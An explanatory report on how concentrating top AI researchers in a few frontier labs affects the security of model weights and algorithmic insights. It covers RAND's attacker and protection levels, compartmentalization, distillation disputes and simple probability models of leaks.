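# Security consequences of clustering top AI researchers in a few organizations

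## What does the clustering of AI researchers have to do with security?

A handful of companies, usually called frontier labs, train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the most capable level of the day, and they hire from a small pool of people who know how to do it. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and most of them have their main offices in or near San Francisco. A rival that copies a finished model, or learns the methods behind it, saves years of work and a great deal of money, and a government may also gain military or intelligence uses. The best people in a field tend to gather in a few places, and in AI this matters for security because it could make the labs' secrets easier to guard or easier to steal.

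### What a lab has to protect

The most obvious thing to steal is a model's weights, the file of learned numbers that make up a trained model. Producing them takes a lab months of computing on thousands of specialised chips, but whoever copies the file can run the model without doing any research.

Algorithmic insight, meaning the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, is less tangible. One example, no longer secret, is the Chinchilla scaling law, a rule DeepMind published in 2022 for how much text a model of a given size should train on. A lab that knew the rule before its rivals could have built a better model for the same computing bill. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research institute RAND, points out that such knowledge sits in code, documents, messages and people's heads at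 once. Some of it can be passed on in a brief conversation or picked up from a glimpse of a screen.

Labs used to publish much of what their researchers knew, but they now publish far less. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training time for several of their largest systems. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) cites 2025 Financial Times reporting that Google DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers. As labs publish less, their researchers become more attractive targets for anyone seeking that knowledge.

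Security specialists call anyone with authorised access an insider, whether employee or contractor, and worry about insiders who misuse that access willingly, under pressure or by mistake. The attack surface is all the places, systems and people through which an attacker could reach a secret. For a weights file, it includes the servers that store the file and the accounts that can open it. For an insight, it also includes everyone who was in the meeting where it was discussed. Counterintelligence is the work of finding and stopping spying by foreign states or rivals. It starts with the spy, looking at who is asking questions, whom they approach and what they want. Labs have begun to hire people with that skill. In November, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had hired from the CIA.

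### How tightly the researchers cluster

Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, a collection of databases with entries up to November 2026, attributes the world's most powerful systems to "a handful of companies and research labs". In August 2026, Zeki Data, a British data firm, tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering roles at 10 AI companies. Zeki included roles such as research scientist and machine-learning engineer, and left out managers, executives, interns and customer-facing staff. It worked from public information, so the true number may be higher. Fewer of these people have the experience to train and improve a frontier model, though Nolan, who reported the figures, doesn't say how many there are.

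Staff counts at different labs should be compared with care. Epoch AI's *AI companies* database warns that its total for OpenAI includes many support workers whose counterparts at Google may not count as AI staff. Growth rates are a little safer to compare. According to Zeki's figures, the research and engineering headcount has grown by roughly 97% a year at OpenAI and 152% a year at Anthropic, against 27% at Google DeepMind, which started from a much larger base. At a company that grows by 152% in a year, at least three in five researchers have been there for less than twelve months, so clustering researchers in a few organizations can still leave those organizations with many new staff.

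New hires at leading AI labs often come from rival labs. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

Researchers also clustered before the current boom, but in different places. *Voices of Innovation*, an older study from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, identified leading American AI researchers by their publications and citations and found 62% of them in 10 universities and companies. About 74% had held university posts during the decade studied. University researchers publish their results, so spies had little reason to steal work that would appear in a journal a few months later.

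How tightly AI workers cluster by city depends heavily on whom one counts. In *Which markets have the most Tech Talent specializing in Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), the property firm CBRE counted 751,000 tech workers with AI skills in the United States and Canada in mid-2026, drawing largely on LinkedIn data. Four metropolitan areas (the San Francisco Bay Area, New York, Seattle and Washington, D.C.) held 37% of the American total. That concentration is not extreme, but CBRE's count is about 36 times Zeki's worldwide figure, and most of the people in it have nothing to do with training frontier models. A narrower definition shows tighter clustering. In 2024 the venture capital firm SignalFire placed 35% of American "AI engineers" in Silicon Valley alone and another 23% in Seattle, as GeekWire reported.

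Funding is even more concentrated. The Bay Area has drawn 80% of American venture funding for AI since 2020, according to CBRE. In *Unicorn Market Cap 2026*, the investor Elad Gil (2026) puts about 91% of the value of the world's generative-AI "unicorns" (private companies worth over a billion dollars) there. This measure excludes listed companies such as Alphabet and Meta, and company value is a poor proxy for where people work, but it is a fair guide to where the young companies with the most to lose have their offices. The frontier labs are a special case within the technology industry, since New York had overtaken the Bay Area in total tech workforce by August 2026, according to *New York added 30,640 tech workers in 3 years* (Estrada, 2026).

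### Where they come from

Much of the research on the origins of top AI researchers relies on papers from a single conference, NeurIPS, the field's largest and most prestigious. It accepts between a fifth and a quarter of submissions, and the studies count anyone with an accepted paper as "top-tier". The best-known study, MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, also identifies a "most elite" group, roughly the top 2%. Papers do not list birthplaces, so the studies use the country of a person's first degree as a rough substitute, which means that someone who grew up in Shanghai and went to college in Boston counts as American.

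*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that, by that measure, 27% of top-tier researchers at American institutions in 2019 came from China. The Paulson Institute, MacroPolo's parent, put the share at 38% for 2022, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. In 2026, The Economist applied the same method to a random sample of 600 papers, with almost 4,000 authors, from the December 2025 conference and found a share of roughly 35%. About the same share had an American first degree.

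It is doubtful that NeurIPS authors resemble the staff of a frontier lab. The Economist notes that Chinese academics have strong career reasons to present there, while America's leading talent increasingly works in labs that disclose little. Its analysis of 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 found that 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese institution, but the list includes marketing, design and leadership staff, which probably lowers the share. By contrast, the first 11 researchers Mark Zuckerberg named for Meta's superintelligence lab in June 2025 were all immigrants, seven of them from China, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times story. The Chinese share of "top AI researchers" in America therefore ranges from 15% to over 60%, depending on the list.

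China is the largest source of the foreign talent that American AI depends on, but not the only one. Non-citizens earn nearly half of the AI-relevant doctorates awarded in the United States, according to The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025). IFP's *Immigrant founders are making the United States the global leader in AI* (2025) reports that immigrants founded or co-founded 25 of the 42 American companies on that year's Forbes list of top AI start-ups.

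Origin is part of the security debate because a foreign government may have some hold over a citizen abroad, through relatives, a passport or an appeal to loyalty. These percentages don't measure how often governments use that hold, or how often it works. Researchers have measured whether people stay. Sheehan and Zhuang followed up the 100 Chinese-origin researchers in the 2019 sample who then worked at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were elsewhere. Forty-one of the 87 now worked for companies, many of them after leaving a university. Where researchers work doesn't prove that they are loyal or that they have stolen anything, but the result fits poorly with the idea that this workforce is taking American secrets home.

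The argument sharpened in October 2026, when the FBI arrested a Saudi employee of OpenAI on a so far unproved allegation that he had planted a recording device at its headquarters (Goswami, 2026, *Saudi national arrested over alleged planting of recording device at OpenAI*). Some technology leaders described the industry's reliance on foreign talent as a national security risk, while others see the same people as the country's main advantage. That April, Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI's national security team had called foreign hires a "national strategic asset" and asked for a faster route to citizenship for them (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026, *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies*).

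### Two opposed claims

One side argues that concentrating researchers in a few organizations makes secrets easier to protect. Every organization that keeps a valuable secret needs its own guarded network, hiring checks and staff watching for intruders, and each of these could fail. If three companies hold the secrets instead of thirty, there are fewer networks to secure and monitor. Much of the cost of good security is also fixed. A team that hunts for intruders costs about the same whether it protects one important project or five, so a rich company can afford a better one. And a government that wants to warn the industry about a particular spy has fewer companies to contact.

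The opposing argument is that clustering lets attackers concentrate their budgets. When most of what a state wants is inside two or three companies, it can spend on those companies what it would once have spread over a whole industry. Constantin quotes the chief executive of the intelligence firm Strider, who told reporters that spies target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries. The same reasoning applies to individuals. If a researcher knows a lab's best methods by heart, a state has good reason to make them an enormous job offer, slowly befriend them or threaten them.

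Both claims can be true, but for different attackers. Better security deters a criminal gang with a modest budget, but it may not deter an intelligence service that can keep trying for years. For this reason, RAND's researchers match five levels of protection to five levels of attacker. The disagreement is over whether the effort attackers will make grows faster than the defence the owner can buy as secrets accumulate in one place.

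Much of the debate's vocabulary comes from "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of the widely read essay series Situational Awareness, published in June 2024 by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Aschenbrenner argued that the labs held secrets as important to the nation as the plans for a bomber or a submarine, but guarded them like an ordinary software start-up. The essay treats the theft of algorithmic secrets as a more urgent problem than the theft of model weights, arguing that stealing GPT-4 would do China little good, while the methods for its successors were already taking shape. Aschenbrenner estimated that good methods could help a lab as much as a computing cluster ten or more times larger. Yet thousands of people had access to them, with almost no background checks, and researchers discussed their work at San Francisco parties.

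The essay's remedy depends on the first claim, although the second is the reason for its alarm. Aschenbrenner thought the secrets could be protected because perhaps only dozens of people at a lab truly need to know the details of a given breakthrough, and a lab can vet and monitor that many. In Aschenbrenner's view, labs would also need the government's help to protect the secrets from the most capable states.

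The essay's account of lab security describes 2024 and is now dated. Its boldest forecast was that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in mid-2026. It is hard to tell whether the forecast came true. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model on its cybersecurity index, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the closed models. A gap that short is equally consistent with a steady leak of secrets and with Chinese researchers working things out for themselves.

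### Three things "concentration" can mean

People on both sides mix up three different facts when they talk about concentration: few organizations do the work, few people know a given secret, and many of those people live around one city. Each can change without the others, and sometimes they work against each other.

If two labs merge, there are fewer organizations to protect, but the number of people who know each secret may double if the merged company lets all its researchers read each other's documents. A lab can reduce that number without cutting staff or relocating anyone by dividing researchers into sealed teams, so that each person sees only what the job requires. This is called compartmentalization.

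The number of people who know a given secret is the hardest of these facts to observe from outside. Aschenbrenner's "thousands" with access and "dozens" with a need to know were one former employee's estimates. People also leave, even when the group is small. AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, had 29 named authors, and 13 of them have since left the company, by Zeki's count. DeepMind had published the method, but if it had been secret, those 13 people would have taken it with them.

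The city also matters because staff of rival labs around San Francisco share landlords, gyms, former colleagues and, as Aschenbrenner complained, parties. An agent with a good cover story could meet people from several labs in a week without entering any of their offices, and merging the labs would not change that. Moving one lab to Nevada might make such meetings harder, but it would not change the number of organizations or the number of people with access to each secret.

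## What is there to steal, and why is knowledge harder to guard than files?

Stolen weights give a thief a working model at once, but a stolen algorithmic insight may be more valuable in the long run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the insight's advantage "generative", because a better training method improves every model the thief builds afterwards. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgments of a model's answers to make the model more helpful. A rival that had learned the technique before its inventors published it would not have gained a new model immediately, but could have improved each language model it trained afterwards.

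Using a stolen method takes chips, data and skilled engineers, and a thief without them can do little except sell the method to someone who has them. The size of the thief's computing cluster also matters, because many algorithmic improvements do little in small training runs and help more as the runs grow (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). In an example with invented numbers, a design makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Such methods are worth most to thieves who are already close behind, such as a large foreign AI company. Stolen weights have a wider market, since anyone who can rent enough machines can run them.

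An expert who examines a model's weights file can work out some of the methods behind it. A lab that wants to protect its methods therefore has to protect its weights too, and take further measures.

### One recipe, many copies

A weights file is large, and a lab can confine it to a few servers and look into any large transfer of data out of them. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in October 2026, has three trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). At one byte each, they would fill three terabytes, more than most laptops can hold.

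Knowledge is harder to confine than files. Suppose a lab has worked out a training recipe, a set of techniques and settings that lets it reach a given level of ability with far less computing power than its rivals need. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list four properties that affect how easily such a secret leaks: complexity and size, access, medium, and observability.

The full recipe may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which nobody can memorise, but its most valuable trick may fit into two sentences. Access is usually broad, because the recipe is needed by the researchers who invented it, the engineers who run it and perhaps the staff who maintain the machines. A spy could approach any of them. The recipe also exists in several forms, so a thief can copy the code, take a document or get a researcher talking, and blocking one of these routes leaves the others open. Parts of the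 recipe also differ in observability, which is how much an outsider can infer from the finished product. Rivals could see that some models had begun to reason through problems before answering, but a small training trick may leave no visible sign.

The recipe's value to a thief also depends on its transferability and shelf life. Transferability is how well it works on other models, hardware and tasks. Shelf life is how long it gives an advantage, which can range from weeks to years depending on how soon a better method replaces it or someone else discovers it independently.

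The RAND team saw no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. The attention mechanism, which is central to the transformer design behind modern language models, is compact enough that someone could have given it away at a party or on an overheard phone call.

Labs treat even short facts about their work as secrets. The evaluation group METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying that it could accelerate other developers. Even numbers that an employee could memorise in seconds can help competitors. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on publishing the company's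 perplexity figures, which measure how well its models predict text. Pachocki accepted that they would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought that shared safety measures mattered more. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that revealing roughly how much computing the company's models need could hurt the company competitively.

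### What RAND asked its experts

RAND first built its framework for weights, in the 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* by Sella Nevo and colleagues. According to *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, that report identified 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at a secret, in nine categories that range from running unauthorised code to human intelligence and attacks through suppliers. For the July 2026 report on insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept all 38 and added six, mainly because people can pass on insights, unlike weights, by talking. The additions include the risk from former employees, glimpses of a screen over someone's shoulder, and elicitation, or drawing information out of people in conversation.

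The researchers consulted 20 experts, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely, and held longer interviews with eight experts. The experts answered yes or no to whether each class of attacker could carry out each attack and whether defenders could counter it. The researchers combined the answers into scores from 1 to 5 and compared the attackers' abilities with the strength of the defences to find where a proposed level of protection was too weak or too strong.

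A high score therefore means that many of the experts thought an attack could work. It doesn't measure how often anyone tries the attack or succeeds. Most of the experts came from security, and only one had expertise in AI research. The report refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix covers compartmentalization, so it's hard to check how much the experts disagreed about a particular attack.

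The twenty invited experts, three of them specialists in human intelligence, rated human intelligence threats and weaknesses in a lab's own staff and procedures as highly feasible for attackers at every level, including amateurs. Many leaks require almost nothing of the attacker. An employee says too much at a conference, a former employee talks about an old project, or someone leaves a password where others can find it. An amateur with $1,000 can hardly bribe a senior researcher, but could exploit leaks like these. The ratings of so few people can't establish how common such leaks are, but they are plausible because firewalls don't stop people from talking about their work.

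### Five kinds of attacker and five levels of protection

Both RAND reports sort attackers by operational capacity (OC), which combines skill, time, money and existing infrastructure.

| Level | People | Time | Budget for one operation | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
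| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Leading criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders |
| OC4 | 100 specialists | A year | Up to $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities |

Insiders share a level with criminal syndicates, despite having much less money and skill, because they start with access and cost about as much to defend against. The step from OC4 to OC5 matters most for clustering. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but it reserves OC5 for the few operations that the most capable states care about most. A state could therefore target every leading lab at the OC5 level if there were three of them, but not if there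 were thirty.

RAND matches these attackers with five weight security levels (WSL1 to WSL5) and five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5). Each level includes everything in the levels below it and should probably stop attackers at the same numbered level. For level 5, RAND says only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority state operations. A lab can choose a different level on each scale, so it might protect its weights at WSL4 and its insights only at ISL2 if it thought spies were mainly after the weights.

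The two scales diverge early. At WSL2, a lab keeps its weights only on servers, not laptops, which rules out whole categories of attack. Labs can't do the same for insights, because researchers have to write code, read documents and talk to each other.

### Dividing up what people know

Because so much of the knowledge has to stay within reach of the people who use it, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalization the central principle of insight security. They aim to reduce the number of places that contain a complete insight and the number of people who know all of it, so that a spy who gets into one compartment steals only one part of the lab's knowledge.

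They illustrate the levels with an imaginary lab that has a valuable training recipe. Dr. Chen, who works on training data, wants to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of data. If the lab doesn't restrict internal sharing, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to a laptop. ISL1 adds ordinary protections such as encryption and stronger logins, but any employee can still open the file. At ISL2, employees are supposed to share only what a colleague needs, though only good habits enforce this. Chen's manager asks the head of the training team, who sends a summary that leaves out the recipe.

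ISL3 makes the divisions formal. Each compartment has a codeword, a list of authorised people and its own confidentiality agreement, and software controls who can open what. When a researcher with access to the recipe writes Chen a summary that omits the techniques, the system raises an alert because their two compartments have never exchanged material. The lab also screens new staff, monitors employees' computer use for unusual behaviour, and bans personal devices and removable drives from AI research. Employees would notice the difference, but security-conscious defence contractors already work in much the same way.

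At ISL4, each compartment has its own encryption keys, so a hacker who controls every server in Chen's department still can't read the recipe. Two people have to approve the summary, and Chen's copy carries a hidden mark that would identify it if it leaked. Staff also need approval for some foreign travel, and those with access to the most sensitive insights must report relationships that could expose them to pressure.

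ISL5 would make part of the lab more like a secret government facility. Chen would no longer know who works on the recipe. The two teams would occupy separate shielded buildings with no network between them, and staff would carry the summary across on approved storage media under a two-person rule. Nobody could work on the insights from home, and some employees might have to live on site. Only people cleared by one country's government would see the most sensitive material, and it would not be routinely shared with foreign nationals. At American labs that recruit heavily abroad, this could exclude many of the people who do the work.

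The experts agreed that compartmentalization was necessary, but not on how far to take it. Some with a background in conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofed rooms and shielded buildings were worth the money, while most of those with a background in intelligence thought them essential for defending against a state. Both sides generally accepted that strong security was needed and that the strictest measures would be expensive, but they differed over whether a particular lab's secrets were worth that much disruption.

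Chen's case is also an easy one for RAND's method, because the recipe is complicated and Chen needs only one fact about it. The Chinchilla scaling law would have been much harder to protect this way, because it is so short that any summary useful to the data team would have revealed it. Researchers also make progress by combining ideas from different areas, which becomes very difficult when nobody may belong to two compartments. A coding assistant that can read a lab's entire codebase may show users material from compartments closed to them. Encryption can't protect what people remember, so a lab can protect its simplest ideas only by limiting how many people learn them and giving those people good reasons to keep quiet.

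### What a theft is worth now

This disruption is justified only if the secrets are very valuable. RAND's case for their value rests on how fast methods improve. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, or roughly a threefold gain each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates a faster gain of about sixfold a year, or a halving every four to five months. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in what models can do, though computing remained perhaps the most important resource.

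When progress is faster, a single secret loses its value sooner. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a trick that doubles efficiency puts its owner seven or eight months ahead of the trend. If they become six times as efficient, the same trick gives a lead of less than five months. But faster progress makes a complete set of a lab's latest methods more valuable, because a year of research is then equivalent to six times the computing power instead of three.

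A tenfold gain from good methods, the low end of Aschenbrenner's estimate, would equal about two years of progress at the older rate or 15 months at the newer one. China's leading companies don't appear to be that far behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, by finding when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. A Mozilla report put the lag of Chinese open-weight models at four months, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware).

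If a 93-day lag came entirely from inferior methods, stealing all the leader's methods would be equivalent to having only 1.3 to 1.6 times as much computing power. This rough estimate may be too low. Raschka notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the true gap in methods could be wider. A rival could also combine the stolen methods with good ideas of its own and overtake the victim.

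Stolen weights can lose their advantage very quickly. A thief who copied Claude Fable 5.1's weights the day it reached its score, at the start of September 2026, would have had about two months before Moonshot gave away a model with the same score. Such advantages may be shrinking, since the best score on Epoch AI's index of capabilities grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. But equal scores on a broad index can hide differences in particular skills. Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity, and an intelligence service might do a lot with a superior hacking tool in that time. Weights that a lab has decided not to release would keep their value for longer.

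The number of thieves who could use a stolen method may also be growing. IT之家 reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and that outsiders had generally overestimated the figure. The pseudonymous commenter backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, saw a problem for some proposals for international control, which assume that methods can safely become public because governments will monitor every cluster large enough to use them. If good models need less computing than expected, unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough. Another commenter replied that "most" models leaves room for Anthropic's flagships to have used more.

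Some insights don't require a giant training run. After training a model on a huge body of text, its developer improves it in a cheaper stage called post-training. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models predicted text equally well. Among these models, capability still rose 52% as fast as it did among the best open-weight models overall (plausible range 35% to 75%), mainly because of better post-training. Ivanov isn't sure the result holds for the leading labs' closed models. If it does, a small team that stole good post-training methods could apply them to a base model it downloaded for free.

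### Getting the same thing without stealing it

A rival may not need to break into a lab if it can learn enough from the lab's products. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. This is a normal research technique that labs use on their own models, but American companies forbid rivals to distill theirs. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies called this the core of the companies' AI strategy and wrote that it made development much faster and cheaper.

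Moonshot disputes that account. According to the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the company says Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, improved so much because of original changes to its architecture. 佘 argues that copying outputs can help a company follow the leader but not become the leader, and adds that K3.1 Pro improved again after American labs had strengthened their defences against distillation.

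Neither side has proved its case. A token count doesn't show how much the tokens improved any model. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, which came out in July, so some of its ability may date from before the defences tightened. But 佘 has a point about the limits of distillation, because a model's answers show what it can do and much less about how its makers trained it. Distillation is therefore a better substitute for stolen weights than for stolen insights, and it works only on models that outsiders can use.

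Rivals can also gain insights without stealing them, by reading published research or making the discoveries themselves. The examples of high-impact insights in RAND's report, including the transformer and the Chinchilla law, all come from published research. DeepSeek made some of its own advances, and according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, its V3 and R1 models rivalled leading American ones on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the computing. But independent discovery is expensive. Analysts put DeepSeek's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. The company reported spending $5.6 million on computing for V3's final training run, but that figure excluded all the earlier research and experiments. A thief with the right notes could skip many of those experiments, including the failures, which rarely appear in published papers.

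Secrecy can therefore delay a capable rival, but probably not for ever. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, similarly concludes that export controls and related tools can delay the spread of AI but may not contain it permanently. Secrecy probably delays rivals longest when it protects unpublished methods and unreleased models, which they can't download, distil or read about.

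## Do fewer organizations mean fewer leaks?

If several labs know the same unpublished method, a thief needs to steal it from only one of them. Merging or closing some of the labs removes opportunities for theft. A short formula gives the size of this effect, but public records don't supply its inputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, which could mean that such thefts are rare or that victims don't detect or disclose them. The inputs below are therefore illustrative. They show how the risk responds when one input changes, not how large the risk actually is.

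### Counting labs

Suppose that n labs hold the same secret and that thieves have a probability p of getting it from any one lab in a given year, whatever happens at the others. Each lab keeps the secret for the year with probability 1 − p, so all of them keep it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of ten labs has an independent 10% chance of a leak each year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 65%. With three labs, it is 27%. Going from ten labs to three therefore cuts the risk by more than half, even if no lab improves its security.

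This calculation keeps p at 10% while the number of labs falls. But if seven of ten labs close, an intelligence service that was targeting all ten can move its officers to the remaining three, which security researchers call displacement. If the yearly risk at each of the three rises to about 30%, the chance of at least one leak returns to 65%, the same as with ten labs.

The simplest assumptions about attackers would produce a rise to 30%. If a state divides a fixed amount of effort evenly among the labs, each of three labs faces 3.3 times as much as each of ten would. If the last hour of spying achieves as much as the first, the risk at each lab rises to about 30%. Effort usually has diminishing returns, though, because attackers try the easiest routes first. If 3.3 times the effort were only 1.8 times as effective, each lab's risk would be about 17.5% and the chance of a leak 44%, so concentration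 would keep about half of its advantage.

Large operations may also succeed where many small ones fail, and a state can mount top-priority (OC5) operations against only a few targets. If an ordinary operation succeeds 10% of the time and a top-priority one 50%, the chance of at least one leak is 88% for three labs under top-priority attack, compared with 65% for ten labs under ordinary attack.

Whether a state makes that effort depends on what it would gain. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Varian models a contest whose outcome depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. Each side compares the cost of a unit of effort with the value of winning. If the defender has the lower ratio of cost to value, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter it. If the attacker has the lower ratio, the defender has to make its full effort and the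 attacker keeps trying.

Concentration gives a lab more to lose and a thief more to gain. If a lab holds three times as many secrets and their value triples for both sides, the same side still wins in this model. The outcome can change if a state also wants the secrets for military reasons, because the company doesn't count that military value and so spends too little on defence. Real contests are less all-or-nothing than the model.

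### Counting people

The same formula works for people. If 6,000 researchers all know a secret, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 45%. The chance is the same whether they work in three firms of 2,000 or ten firms of 600. If only 600 people know the secret, it falls to about 6%. The number of people with access therefore matters more than the number of employers, and a merger that widens access can increase the risk.

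The individual leak rate in this example is invented, but one paper has tried to estimate something similar. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) used a closely related formula to estimate how long a large conspiracy could stay secret. Grimes took three real scandals, counted the people who might have known about each, and assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each came out. The American surveillance programme PRISM, with up to 30,000 people and six years of secrecy, gave a rate of about 4 in a million per person per year. The Tuskegee syphilis study, in which American health officials withheld treatment from infected men, gave almost the same rate. A scandal over unsound forensic work at the FBI, with about 500 people and six years of secrecy, gave 245 in a million.

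The table applies the formula above to the two extremes, using the invented rate. Its last row is close to Aschenbrenner's figure of "dozens" of people with a need to know.

| People who know the secret | 4 in a million each | 1 in 10,000 each | 2.45 in 10,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 2% | 45% | 77% |
| 600 | 0.2% | 6% | 14% |
| 60 | 0.02% | 0.6% | 1.5% |

Grimes deliberately used high headcounts, such as the entire staff of the National Security Agency for PRISM, which lowers the estimated rates. But all three secrets came out, and leaving out secrets that never did raises the rates. The people who exposed these scandals also had different motives from an engineer who sells a training recipe to a spy, and such a sale might never become public. These rates make 1 in 10,000 reasonable only as an example.

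The risk of a leak also depends on how long a secret has to be kept. If each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking it per year, the chance that at least one of 6,000 people does so is 26% over six months and 83% over three years. A lab that expects a method to be obsolete by next spring can therefore tell more people about it, at the same risk, than a lab that expects to rely on it for years.

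In practice, many more people can have access to secrets than need it. According to five people quoted in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), OpenAI kept most of its code in one repository, where anyone with access could see the details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. The density of the code may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now sift through that much material. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one doesn't hold its model weights or other critical details of its models. If the five people are right, many employees could have leaked secrets they didn't need for their work.

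### How much one breach exposes

The formula for labs gives the chance that a secret leaks from at least one lab. This chance is lower with fewer labs because every lab is assumed to hold a copy of the same secret. But labs also have secrets of their own. Suppose 30 different secrets are split evenly among either ten labs or three, and a breach exposes everything a lab holds. If each lab has a 10% chance of being breached each year, thieves steal an average of three secrets a year in both cases.

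However, concentration replaces frequent small losses with rare large ones. With ten labs, there is a breach in most years, but thieves rarely take much at once, and the chance of losing ten or more secrets in a year is about 1%. With three labs, most years pass without a breach, but that chance is 27%.

Ten secrets stolen from one lab are probably more useful to a thief than ten stolen from several, because the techniques in a training recipe depend on each other. Labs can reduce this danger by compartmentalizing their secrets. If each of the three labs divides its ten secrets equally among five sealed compartments, and a thief can enter only one, a breach exposes two secrets instead of ten. A concentrated lab therefore has to recreate internally some of the separation that used to exist between companies.

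### The least careful lab

So far we have assumed that every lab has the same level of risk. Real labs differ, and a thief who can get the same secret from any of them will look for the easiest target. Hirshleifer (1983) gave economists terms for situations like this in *From weakest-link to best-shot*. Economists had usually assumed that a public good, such as a city's defences, depended on the sum of everyone's contributions. He pointed out that it could instead depend on the smallest contribution (the weakest-link rule) or the largest (the best-shot rule).

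Varian illustrates the rules with a city wall. If the wall's strength depends on the builders' combined effort, one builder can make up for another's laziness by working harder. If attackers climb over at the lowest point, extra work elsewhere on the wall doesn't help. If the city has several walls, one inside another, only the highest matters. A secret that several labs share follows the weakest-link rule, because good security at nine labs doesn't help if the tenth leaks it.

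In Varian's analysis, a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as more participants join, but only if the participants differ. A larger group is more likely to include someone who finds security unusually expensive or has little to lose from a failure. If the participants are identical, adding more doesn't change how much effort each one makes. The effect of having fewer labs therefore depends at least as much on which labs disappear as on how many do.

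Suppose nine labs each have a 5% yearly risk of leaking a shared secret and a tenth, poorly protected lab has a 40% risk. The chance of at least one leak is 62%. If the poorly protected lab closes, the chance falls to 37%. If seven of the other labs close instead, leaving three, it falls only to 46%. A policy aimed at the worst-protected lab can therefore reduce the risk of a leak more than a merger that eliminates several well-protected ones.

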